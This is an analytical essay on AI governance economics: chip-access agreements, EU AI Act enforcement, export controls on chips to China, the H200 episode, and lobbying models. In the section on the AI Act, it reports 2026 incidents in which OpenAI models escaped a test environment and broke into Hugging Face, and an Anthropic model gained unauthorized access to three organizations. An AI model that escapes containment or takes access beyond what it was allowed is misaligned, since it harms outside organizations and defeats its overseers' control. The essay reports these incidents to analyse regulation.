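Belfield aims to prevent "compute havens," countries that attract developers with weak rules as tax havens attract profits. Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Few companies can supply them, and all are in the United States or allied countries. Many steps in the supply chain have between one and three producers, while goods under nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

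In the contest with two firms in each country, foreign firms offset half of any cut in home effort by increasing their own. If one of the two foreign firms could not get more chips, the other would offset only a third of the cut. If neither could, they would offset none of it in this way.

Belfield raises three objections to the agreement. It would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips. It would divide countries into those allowed to have the technology and those that are not, which importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent. It could also antagonize China. Belfield replies that existing American export controls already have these drawbacks, and that the agreement would at least let countries regain access by adopting rules.

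Belfield's proposal counted the United States among the countries with frontier regulation because an executive order required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An honest certifier might now have to fail the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and the agreement has no obvious way to withhold chips from it. The agreement could stop leakage to small havens, but it would do little about the race between the largest powers.

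### The AI Act's reach over foreign developers

The AI Act relies on market access, since it applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. The Commission can evaluate models and, under *Article 93* as published by the AI Act Service Desk, ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

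The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. In the earlier example, the maximum fine is 3 and complying everywhere with the first rule costs 7, so a developer that expected only the fine each year would rather pay it. It would comply if it also saw more than a 20 percent chance of losing the European market, because 20 percent of 20 is 4, which together with the fine equals the cost of complying. The power to restrict sales is therefore the stronger threat, if developers believe the Commission would use it.

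The first test concerns incidents from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

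### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this plainly covers the incidents, since it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an anonymous Commission official disagrees. The official said that the Commission will not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

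The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This may help the Commission, because the models did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a way of gathering data outside a laboratory or simulation, which seems to describe something a company does deliberately.

Pistillo makes a different argument. If a company gives its own staff a system to work with, it has arguably put that system into service, and the Act then treats the model inside it as placed on the market. A separate exemption for scientific research would cover a model built only to study, say, how deception arises, but not one that helps develop the next product. Tests before any internal use would stay exempt. The argument has weak points. The Act refers to a company's own use "in the Union," while the American developers do most of their work elsewhere, and one of the Act's recitals (explanatory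 notes) exempts models used for purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights.

This could matter for OpenAI. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) quotes the company's technical report, which says that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. On Pistillo's reading, much would depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using that model in their ordinary work.

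### Danger before any sale

The legal dispute reflects a general limit of market-access conditions, which apply to products, while part of the danger arises when a developer is training a model, testing it or using it for its own research. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A recall can't undo harm from a model that nobody outside the company has bought. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down one model and switched to another.

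A state can partly overcome this by refusing to admit a model unless the developer shows that it also took care during development. The Commission reads the Act this way, and told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Companies that sign the Code of Practice likewise promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

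This pressure still depends on future sales. If a developer expects winning to be worth 1,000, mainly because its systems will speed up its own research, European revenue of 20 is only 2 percent of the prize. A government project that sells nothing would have no European revenue to lose. The state where a developer works can inspect its laboratories and stop a training run directly, so foreign market rules are a poor substitute for domestic regulation in these cases.

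### Trade law and retaliation

WTO rules generally require a country to treat imported goods no worse than similar domestic ones. The AI Act applies the same thresholds to all developers, but almost all the developers it affects most are American, so the United States could argue that the Act discriminates in practice. The EU can reply that the thresholds depend on a model's capabilities and compute, and that a European developer would face the same duties if it reached them. For services, which include most commercial AI, the duty of equal treatment applies only in sectors where a country has accepted it.

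Rules about how a foreign company makes its product are more controversial, but they can be lawful. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing boats protect sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban in 1998 because the United States had applied it unfairly, then accepted a more flexible version in 2001. An AI rule would have a better chance if it let foreign developers prove safety in their own way and if the EU had first tried to negotiate. Belfield's proposal would instead run up against the WTO's limits on export bans, and would probably need the national security exception.

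A ruling might not settle the dispute, because the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The United States has blocked appointments to it.

American retaliation is the more immediate risk. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. In December the US Trade Representative named European firms, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in response to EU digital rules. The Commission answered that its rules apply equally to all companies. A 2023 law lets the EU restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to change EU policies.

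Whether such a threat works depends on what each side expects. Suppose an AI rule is worth 8 a year to the EU and costs the United States 2 a year. A tariff would cost the EU 12 a year and the United States 3. If the EU will keep the rule regardless, the tariff only adds to American losses. But if one year of tariffs would make the EU give in, the tariff costs the United States 3 once and saves it 2 every year afterwards. The EU would give in if it expected the tariff to last as long as the rule, because it would lose 12 a year to protect something worth 8.

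In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Belfield would also withhold chips, but from countries that fail to regulate AI rather than those that regulate American technology companies. Europe's planned AI gigafactories will run on American chips, so the EU would find the threat to restrict chips harder to dismiss than a tariff on wine.

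## Export controls and research incentives on both sides

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers since 2022. Such export controls slow foreign developers at first, but they also change how much chip makers in both countries invest in research, so their effect several years later can be quite different.

### Five effects of a ban

A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival country has at least five effects:

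- Foreign developers pay more for compute, because they have to use weaker chips, smuggle in better ones or rent computers abroad.
- Foreign chip makers gain a protected market, which gives them more money and more reason to invest.
- Home chip makers lose revenue that could have paid for research.
- Home developers may get cheaper chips, if supply was short before the ban.
- The foreign state responds, for example by subsidizing its chip makers or withholding goods that the home country needs.

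In the earlier chip market, with 100 chips to sell and demand of 80 − p in each country, the price without a control is 30 and each country gets 50 chips. If the home state lets suppliers export only 30 chips, foreign developers bid the price abroad up to 50, and the other 70 chips sell at home for 10 each. The suppliers' revenue falls from 3,000 to 2,200. Home developers gain only because supply is fixed. If suppliers could make any number of chips at a cost of 30 each, the home price would stay at 30.

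Dearer compute abroad also changes the race between developers. In the contest model, if N firms compete and their costs per unit of effort add up to C, total effort is

X = (N − 1)V/C,

and a firm with unit cost c wins with probability 1 − cX/V. With two firms in each country, V at 100 and every cost at 1, X is 75. If a control raises the foreign firms' unit cost to 1.5, X falls to 60, and the home country's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent. Foreign effort drops from 37.5 to 12, while home effort rises from 37.5 to 48. If danger depends on total effort, the control makes the race safer even though home firms race harder. The benefit is smaller if the control also makes chips cheaper at home. If the home firms' unit cost drops to 0.8, total effort falls only to 65.

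### An early and a late period

Prices respond to a control within months, but a chip maker may need years to turn extra investment into better chips. A model with two periods can separate these effects. Let M₁ be the number of chips that a control keeps from foreign developers in the early period, and M₂ the number in the late period. For each chip that the control blocks early, foreign chip makers invest more and can supply g extra chips late. Compared with open sales, foreign developers have M₁ fewer chips early, and their late supply changes by

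gM₁ − M₂.

A control that slows the rival now therefore speeds it up later if gM₁ is greater than M₂.

Suppose foreign chip makers would supply 40 chips early and 80 late without a control, and foreign developers would import 60 in each period.

| Home state's policy | Foreign developers' chips, early | Late, if g = 0.5 | Late, if g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell in both periods | 100 | 140 | 140 |
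| Ban in both periods | 40 | 110 | 170 |
| Ban early, sell late | 40 | 170 | 230 |
| Sell early, ban late without warning | 100 | 80 | 80 |

A lasting ban slows the rival in both periods when g is 0.5, but when g is 1.5 the rival ends up with more chips than open sales would have given it. Lifting a ban after the first period speeds up the rival at any positive g, because M₂ is then zero. This assumes the foreign state lets the chips in. If it refuses them, its developers have only as many chips as under a lasting ban.

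A late export ban cuts the rival's late chip supply most, but only if the rival doesn't expect it. A rival that expects a ban will stockpile chips or invest in making its own. The home state would therefore like to convince the rival that sales will continue. In *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, Bai, Jin and Lu (2025) study how a government can shape foreign innovation through commitments about its future policy. A government that has cut off sales before would struggle to make a commitment to continued sales believable.

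An export control that reduces research at home can shrink the home lead even when it slows the rival. Suppose each chip blocked in the early period leaves home developers with h fewer chips in the late period. The home lead in the late period then shrinks if (g + h)M₁ is greater than M₂. With M₁ and M₂ both at 60, g at 0.9 and h at 0.2, the rival has 6 fewer chips in the late period than under open sales, while home developers have 12 fewer.

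The value of g depends on how much the foreign state would have invested anyway. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American controls, and only investment beyond such plans counts toward g. The value also depends on whether foreign chip makers can buy the machines that make advanced chips. Extra money helps them less if they can't, so a state can hold g down by restricting equipment as well as chips.

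The home state must also decide how much each period matters. If it values setting the rival back by one chip early as much as by w chips late, and ignores costs at home, a lasting ban is worthwhile when wM₁ + M₂ exceeds gM₁. If M₁ and M₂ are equal and g is 1.5, w must exceed 0.5. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within a few years would set w much higher than 0.5. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) similarly argues that different forecasts of AI progress and of China's path call for different export policies.

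### What published models find

Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, built a model of many countries and industries in which larger markets give firms more reason to do research and imports carry knowledge to the country that buys them. They used patent citations to estimate how strongly knowledge follows trade, then simulated a rise in the cost of exporting American goods with both civilian and military uses to China. Chinese firms in those industries did more research, but their technology still got worse because the knowledge they lost from imports outweighed the extra research. In the two-period model, this would make g negative. American firms did less research, and real income fell by 0.39 percent in China and 0.06 percent in the United States.

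The best policy in this model depends on what the American government wants. If it cares only about American income, it should subsidize exports to China in industries such as information technology. The best set of tariffs and subsidies then raises American income by 3.95 percent and Chinese income by 6.49 percent. If it also wants to make China poorer, it should tax those exports so heavily that they stop. American income then rises by 1.43 percent and Chinese income falls by 1.05 percent. These estimates cover trade in all kinds of goods. Buyers may learn less from an AI chip than from most other goods, because copying one requires factories that China doesn't have.

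In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) study policies that make foreign producers less productive, such as withholding chip-making equipment. Mild sabotage only makes imports more expensive. By their formula, if foreign costs rise by 10 percent for goods that make up 1 percent of spending, real income at home falls by about 0.1 percent. Severe sabotage can raise home income because foreign producers can no longer compete and production moves to the home country. For semiconductors, they find that partial sabotage would make the United States poorer, while complete sabotage would make it richer.

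*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao 2024) models the race between chip factories. The CHIPS Act bars companies that take its subsidies from expanding in China. Miao finds that this can help Chinese chip makers that lag behind, because it leaves them their home market whenever trade breaks down. But lagging firms also learn from the leaders, and Miao estimates that they pay 22 percent of what the leader pays for the same research. If the restrictions cut off enough of this learning, they can hold Chinese firms back.

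*Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, finds that a government has no reason to impose export controls if it cares only about consumption, but does if it also values technological leadership, much like the security premium B. If tighter controls make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy is between free trade and a full ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another game-theoretic model with a similar result, in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose ones are easy to evade.

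| Model | Does research respond? | Does knowledge cross borders? | Does the foreign state respond to controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Yes, in both countries | Yes, through trade | No |
| Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman | No | No | No |
| Miao | Yes | Yes, from leaders to followers | No |
| *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* | Yes | Yes, through licensing | Yes, by retaliating with some probability |

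Retaliation is only one way a foreign state can respond. None of these results covers a state that turns down chips the home state offers, as China did in 2026.

### The cost to American suppliers

The most thorough study of American firms is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. They identified the American suppliers of 732 Chinese companies and institutions on American control lists and compared those suppliers with similar firms in the same industry. When a customer was added to a list, the supplier's shares fell 2.5 percent relative to their expected return, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them together. Affected suppliers also lost revenue and cut jobs, and within three years they had not found replacement customers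 at home or in friendly countries.

Their capital spending, however, did not fall significantly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) looked directly at innovation in 2024 and found no harm across thirty firms. Both findings suggest that h was small in those years. But they describe the early effects of controls, and a firm may keep its research budget steady for some time before cutting it in response to a smaller market.

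The market at stake is large. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reports that China bought 31.4 percent of the world's semiconductors in 2022 and that American firms had 53.4 percent of the Chinese market. Chinese purchases from American firms therefore made up about 17 percent of world sales. CSIS describes a worst case, a "death spiral" in which lower revenue reduces research, which lowers revenue further. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) models the loss of the whole Chinese market but acknowledges that the actual controls have been much more limited.

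Nvidia's later experience does not look like a death spiral. By October 2025, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the company's share of China's market had dropped from 95 percent to zero. Yet its revenue that quarter reached a then-record $57 billion because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply.

Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, accept that lost Chinese sales may not reduce output while factories are running at full capacity. They argue that these sales still matter for research, because firms decide how much to invest based on the market they expect years from now. Controls were less of a burden during the Cold War, when the U.S. government paid for much of the research itself. It funded 65 percent of American research and development in 1960 but only 19 percent in 2024.

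Controls can also affect developers directly. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. The order covered every foreigner, including those inside the United States, so Anthropic effectively had to shut the models down everywhere. The government restored access 18 days later. Bloomfield and Gordon point out that during that time the control cost Anthropic its sales in every market, not only in China.

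### How Chinese firms adapted

Some of the best evidence on how export controls affect Chinese research comes from an older US rule, which in 2007 restricted exports to China of 59 kinds of product with possible military uses. Another 18 were on the draft list but were removed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the 18 removed from the draft. The first group's imports of restricted products from the United States fell by about 90 percent. Its research spending rose by 49 percent and its patent applications by 41 percent, relative to the comparison firms. Its Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted products.

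This is strong evidence that controls encourage research, but research spending and patents don't measure the quality of the resulting products. Ma and colleagues find more Chinese research but worse Chinese technology. American officials also dropped products from the list partly because they mattered less to the military, and China's government may have had its own reasons to promote work on those that stayed on it.

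Early evidence on AI concerned how much developers could do with weaker chips. In November 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an open model that was among the best available at the time. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, showed that Tencent had trained it on H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Tencent's techniques included building the model from many smaller "experts" and storing numbers less precisely. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 followed, and also drew wide attention for using relatively little compute. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) replied that DeepSeek's main models depended on Nvidia chips bought before the controls or rented abroad. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, say V3 and R1 used H800s, which Nvidia made to fit an earlier version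 of the rules. On either account DeepSeek relied on American chips, so its success shows gaps in the early controls as well as efficient engineering.

Jin and colleagues also measured how developers reacted to major American policy announcements, including new controls, by counting forks, the copies programmers make of published code to modify it. Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in China and by 0.012 in the United States. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that save compute, such as model compression. The timing fits the idea that controls push China toward open and efficient AI. But China had already been promoting open-source software, and important new models appeared in the same years, so the controls may explain only part of the change.

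Efficient methods weaken an export control by letting developers get more capability from each chip, an effect that the two-period model doesn't capture. But when a Chinese developer publishes such a method, American developers can apply it to a much larger supply of chips, so the method may widen the capability gap as easily as narrow it.

### The H200 as a test

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse export licenses for these sales. Applicants had to show, among other things, that their exports would not reduce the supply for American customers. The United States also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which passed through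 the country on their way from Taiwan to China. It collected the money when the chips entered the country because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The change in export controls could reduce the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 the US government had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, but the records mark these chips as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

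China's government then kept most of the H200s out. It issued import licenses case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries only in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* noted that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

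On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. The public figures are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, but a Chinese university paid about $60,000 each for two H200s in October. Nvidia must have recorded sales of most of the stockpile in other quarters, or not yet have sold it.

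A model without a foreign state would have predicted a different outcome. The next table uses the 100-chip market again, starting with the export limit of 30. The home state then replaces that limit with a 25 percent charge on the price of each exported chip.

| Policy | Chips exported | Foreign buyers pay | Suppliers' revenue | Charge collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export limit of 30 | 30 | 50 | 2,200 | 0 |
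| 25% charge, foreign state does nothing | 46.7 | 33.3 | 2,667 | 311 |
| 25% charge, foreign state admits only 30 | 30 | 12.5 | 1,000 | 75 |

If the foreign state does nothing, exports rise by more than half, the suppliers earn more, and the home treasury collects 311. If the foreign state admits only 30 chips, exports don't rise, and the suppliers lose more than half their revenue because they no longer collect the chips' scarcity value. A foreign developer with an import license pays 12.5 for a chip that is worth 50 to it. A supplier as powerful as Nvidia could resist this by keeping its price high or refusing to ship.

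H200s remained scarce in China after Washington agreed to sell them, and Chinese developers were still paying for the shortage. By late October 2026, a Chinese quote for a server with eight H200s was about three times its level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

The Chinese government had reasons to accept this. In the two-period model, when a foreign state turns away a chip, its developers lose one chip now and gain g later. The state will do this if it values the later chips more than the one it gives up, and it will value them especially highly if it expects another American ban. That fear was reasonable, since American policy had changed direction several times. Chinese developers and their government disagreed much as Anthropic and the US government did over encryption research, because in both cases the firms wanted to move faster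 than the state.

It is hard to draw firm conclusions from the episode because Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped, and American licensing conditions may also have put off some buyers. But Beijing was already restricting imports before the halt, even though its technology companies wanted more compute. The argument that H200 sales would keep China dependent on American chips assumed that China's government would allow it.

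### China's compute gap and its own chips

James reports that domestic chips have become the main choice in China, but that is weak evidence of how much compute the country has. By Späth's figures, it has about a fifth as much as the United States.

In 2025 FDD reported that Huawei's Ascend chips have lower memory bandwidth, weaker links between chips and immature software, which lengthen training and limit the size of models. Answering users' requests is easier to divide among separate machines than training, so a Chinese developer could run its finished models on Ascend chips and save its Nvidia chips for training.

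Equipment is probably the tighter constraint on Chinese chip makers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares current controls with those of the Cold War, cites reports that equipment shortages have caused severe bottlenecks and limited the yield of usable chips. If so, g has been low for advanced chips so far, even though Chinese firms have had strong incentives to invest. It could rise quickly if China learned to make the missing machines.

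### The case for controls and the case against

The case for controls rests on compute being what Chinese developers lack most. FDD notes that Chinese founders have named the controls, rather than money or engineers, as the main limit on their progress. Beijing's handling of the H200 also supports controls in one respect. China protected its chip makers even when Washington was willing to sell, which suggests that it would have built up its own industry anyway and that American bans add little to its incentive to do so. Controls also seem to do little harm to American research while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. And if AI is about to speed up its own development, slowing a rival for two years may matter more than what the rival's chip industry can do in ten.

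The leading country could also use a longer lead for safety. In Gan's model of two countries, a leader that starts six months ahead can pause for only about a year before the follower catches up. Export controls that lengthened the lead would allow a longer pause. But the leader would have to choose to pause, and in the contest model home firms race harder when foreign firms fall behind.

Opponents can read the H200 episode the other way. Beijing may have refused the chips because it had learned from earlier bans not to rely on American chips. If so, the bans raised g, and the damage outlasted them. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that policymakers should ask whether the strategy is working before they tighten it. Castro is president of ITIF, whose supporters include corporations. But Bloomfield and Gordon, who want stricter controls, also observe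 that recent Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months.

This gap may be small partly because of copying, which chip controls do little to prevent. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's knowledge. A control that halved the follower's own research would slow its progress by only about a tenth at first, assuming it still had enough compute to use what it copied.

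Export controls may also use up influence that would be more valuable later. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that restricting China's access to chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain free of American technology. Belfield's proposed agreement, under which countries would have to regulate frontier AI to receive advanced chips, would give no leverage over a country that makes its own. A joint pause would be harder to verify if half the chips came from factories closed to outside inspectors.

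Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the companies that lose sales. The credits would support research directly and give the companies less reason to oppose the controls, though taxpayers would be subsidizing some of the world's richest firms. In the two-period model, the credits would reduce h but leave g unchanged, protecting American research without weakening Chinese chip makers' incentive to catch up.

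## Lobbying for subsidies, protection and lighter rules

In the models so far, governments pursue the national interest, even when they and their firms disagree about what it requires. Real politicians also need campaign money, which companies can supply. A government that values this money as well as the national interest will often choose a different policy from one that values only the national interest.

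### Payments that depend on policy

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, built the standard model of such payments and published the final version in 1994. Some industries have lobbies and others don't. Each lobby offers the government a schedule of contributions, with a sum for each policy the government might choose. The government then sets tariffs to maximize

contributions + a × general welfare,

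where a is the value it places on a dollar of welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. For each industry, the resulting tariff rate t satisfies

t/(1 + t) = [(I − α)/(a + α)] × (z/e).

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, α is the share of the population that belongs to any lobby, z is the ratio of home output to imports, and e is the percentage by which imports fall when the home price rises by 1 percent.

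The formula sets the tariff at the level where the lobbies' gain from a further increase equals the weighted loss from lower imports. If a tariff raises the home price by 1, producers gain 1 on each unit they make. Lobby members also buy goods and share the tariff revenue, so they bear a fraction α of the cost of that transfer, and the lobbies' combined gain is (I − α) times output. The higher price also reduces imports, and each lost unit costs the country the gap between the home price and the world price. This loss has a total weight of a + α, because the government gives it a weight of a and lobby members bear a fraction α of it.

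Suppose an industry has a lobby, α is 0.1, a is 50 and z/e is 5. The right-hand side is then 0.09, which gives a tariff of about 9.9 percent. The same industry without a lobby would face an import subsidy of about 1 percent, because members of the other lobbies want its product to be cheap.

A lobby has to pay the government for the harm its policy does. If the industry in the example makes 500 units, the country imports 100 and the home price is 1, the tariff raises the industry's profit by about 45 and costs the country about 0.4. With a at 50 and no other lobby bidding, the industry must contribute about 20. It is willing to pay this because most of its gain is transferred from consumers and so isn't a loss to the country as a whole.

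### What the tests found

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, tested the model on American non-tariff trade barriers from 1983. They left out tariffs because governments negotiate those with one another, whereas the model describes a government acting alone. As the model predicts, the relation between imports and protection depended on whether an industry had a lobby. In industries without lobbies, protection was higher where imports were a larger share of the market. Protection appeared to fall with import share in industries that had lobbies, but that estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

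Goldberg and Maggi's estimate of a was surprisingly large, between about 50 and 70. They estimated that welfare had a weight of about 0.98 in the government's objective and contributions only 0.02, though they could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. Their estimate of α was also strange, with 84 to 88 percent of the population belonging to a lobby, but the margin of error was wide.

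Gawande and Bandyopadhyay tested the model on American data in 2000, adding the tariffs that industries pay on their inputs. They too found the predicted pattern and a very high weight on welfare. That high weight is hard to reconcile with how little companies give. In the example, the industry had to contribute 4 percent of its sales to get a modest tariff, far more than any American industry spends on campaigns. If companies get valuable protection for much smaller sums, politicians must be selling it cheaply, which would imply a low weight on welfare.

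Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, point out that both tests inferred *a* from the pattern of protection, not from the amount of contributions. They simulated an economy in which nobody buys policy, and an industry with a lobby gets a quota whenever imports pass a set level. When they ran the standard tests on the simulated data, the results seemed to support Grossman and Helpman's model. They also cite a study by Kee, Olarreaga and Silva that did use contributions, from foreign lobbies seeking lower American tariffs. That study found that the government valued contributions five times as much as welfare, which would make *a* 0.2.

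In *What Governments Maximize and Why*, Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga estimated *a* for 54 countries from their tariffs between 1988 and 2000, assuming that every industry had a lobby. The estimates were about 38 for Japan, 26 for the United States, 8 for China and 0.16 for Bangladesh. Governments with low values also tended to rank as more corrupt. Among democracies, *a* was higher where more voters were informed, and lower where advertising was better at swaying the rest. Lowering *a* from 50 to 26 would raise the tariff in the example from 9.9 to 21 percent. No single value of *a* is established, so a modeler should check whether a policy result holds at both high and low values.

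### Lobbying inside a contest between governments

The first model covers a country too small to affect world prices, so foreign governments play no part. In *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, Grossman and Helpman (1995) combine two such political systems in one model, citing Putnam's two-level game as their inspiration. Lobbies in each country first make offers to their own government. The two governments then set trade policy without seeing what the other's lobbies have offered. This is the closest formal precedent for a two-level model of AI competition with lobbying, but its industries consist of many small producers rather than firms racing for a prize, and it includes no shared danger.

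In a trade war, each government sets its policy alone. The home tariff on an imported good then satisfies

t = [(I − α)/(a + α)] × (1 + t)(z/e) + 1/e*,

where e* is the percentage by which foreign exporters cut their supply when the price they receive falls by 1 percent. The first term is the effect of lobbying. The second is the tariff that a government with no interest in contributions would choose to push down the price of imports. If e* is 10, that motive alone gives a tariff of 10 percent. Combined with the lobby in the earlier example, it gives about 21 percent.

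Domestic politics in one country also changes policy in the other. If the home government starts to care less about voters' welfare and raises its tariff on a good for which both countries have lobbies, the foreign government responds by taxing its exporters less or subsidizing them more. This makes the good cheaper for the home country to import. Grossman and Helpman call the possible result a political paradox, in which a government that neglects the public interest might serve its voters well because foreigners believe it will support its industries aggressively.

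If the governments negotiate instead, they stop trying to push down each other's prices, because one side's gain is the other's loss and both economies suffer. Lobbying then affects prices only through the difference in strength between the two countries' lobbies. If an industry is equally powerful in both countries, its lobbies cancel out and prices are the same as under free trade. The agreement serves the politicians, and voters benefit only to the extent that the politicians value their welfare. Each government gets a better deal if it is patient and would do relatively well in a trade war.

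*Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data* (2011) quantifies a model of this kind and finds that tariffs would average 63 percent in a worldwide trade war. Governments would lose 2.9 percent by their own measure of welfare if cooperation broke down, while further negotiations could gain them only 0.5 percent. Decades of trade talks had therefore already secured most of the available benefit, but governments have no comparable agreements on AI.

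### Adding lobbies to the AI race

The following example is an inference that combines Grossman and Helpman's payments with the contest between two countries. It uses the case with two firms in each country, a prize of 100, a security premium of 100 and a disaster loss of 2 per unit of effort. Without lobbying, the premium and the disaster loss balanced, so neither state taxed or subsidized its firms. Now suppose each country's firms form one lobby that offers its government contributions in return for a subsidy.

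In equilibrium, each government behaves as if its security premium had risen by V/(am), where V is the prize and m is the number of firms per country. If V/m is 50, the increase is 1 when a is 50 and 50 when a is 1.

| Weight on welfare (a) | Subsidy to firms' costs | Total effort | Disaster loss per country | Contributions per country | Firms' profit after contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
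| No lobbying | 0 | 75 | 150 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 75.4 | 151 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 78.8 | 158 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 93.8 | 188 | 10 | 2.5 |

Lobbying makes the race more dangerous without helping the firms. Their chances of winning stay even, and competition uses up the subsidy, so they end up poorer by the amount they contribute. But if one country's firms stopped contributing, their government would tax them while the foreign firms kept their subsidy. Firms in both countries would be better off if both governments banned contributions.

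If *a* is as high as Goldberg and Maggi found, contributions hardly matter, and a company would gain more by changing what officials believe. Convincing a government that its security premium is 110 instead of 100 changes policy as much as contributions do when *a* is 5. An outsider who saw only the subsidy could not tell whether officials feared a rival or wanted donations.

AI companies disagree about policy, most clearly about export controls. In the earlier market with 100 chips, limiting exports to 30 cost the suppliers 800 in revenue and left home developers 1,200 better off. The suppliers would pay up to 800 to stop the limit, and the developers up to 1,200 to get it. Developers also gain when foreign rivals' costs rise. In the contest model, a 50% rise increases the home firms' combined profit from 12.5 to 32. Nvidia has argued for selling chips to China, while Anthropic has argued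 for strict controls. The decision to allow H200 sales suited Nvidia, but that alone doesn't show that lobbying caused it.

A developer may even want regulation that raises its own costs if it raises a rival's costs more. Suppose a safety rule costs three of the four firms 4 each. The fourth releases its models openly and can't monitor their use, so complying would cost it 7. That is more than the 6.25 profit it expected, so it drops out. Each of the other three then earns 7.1 after paying for compliance, up from 6.25 before the rule.

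The people who would suffer in a catastrophe are much harder to organize than either group of companies, because there are far more of them, each has little reason to pay for a benefit that everyone would share, and many live abroad. In Grossman and Helpman's terms, they influence the government only as voters. If donors set up a lobby on behalf of everyone at home, the government would weight their losses by a + 1 instead of a. That would double the weight on their safety if a were 1, but change it little if a were 50.

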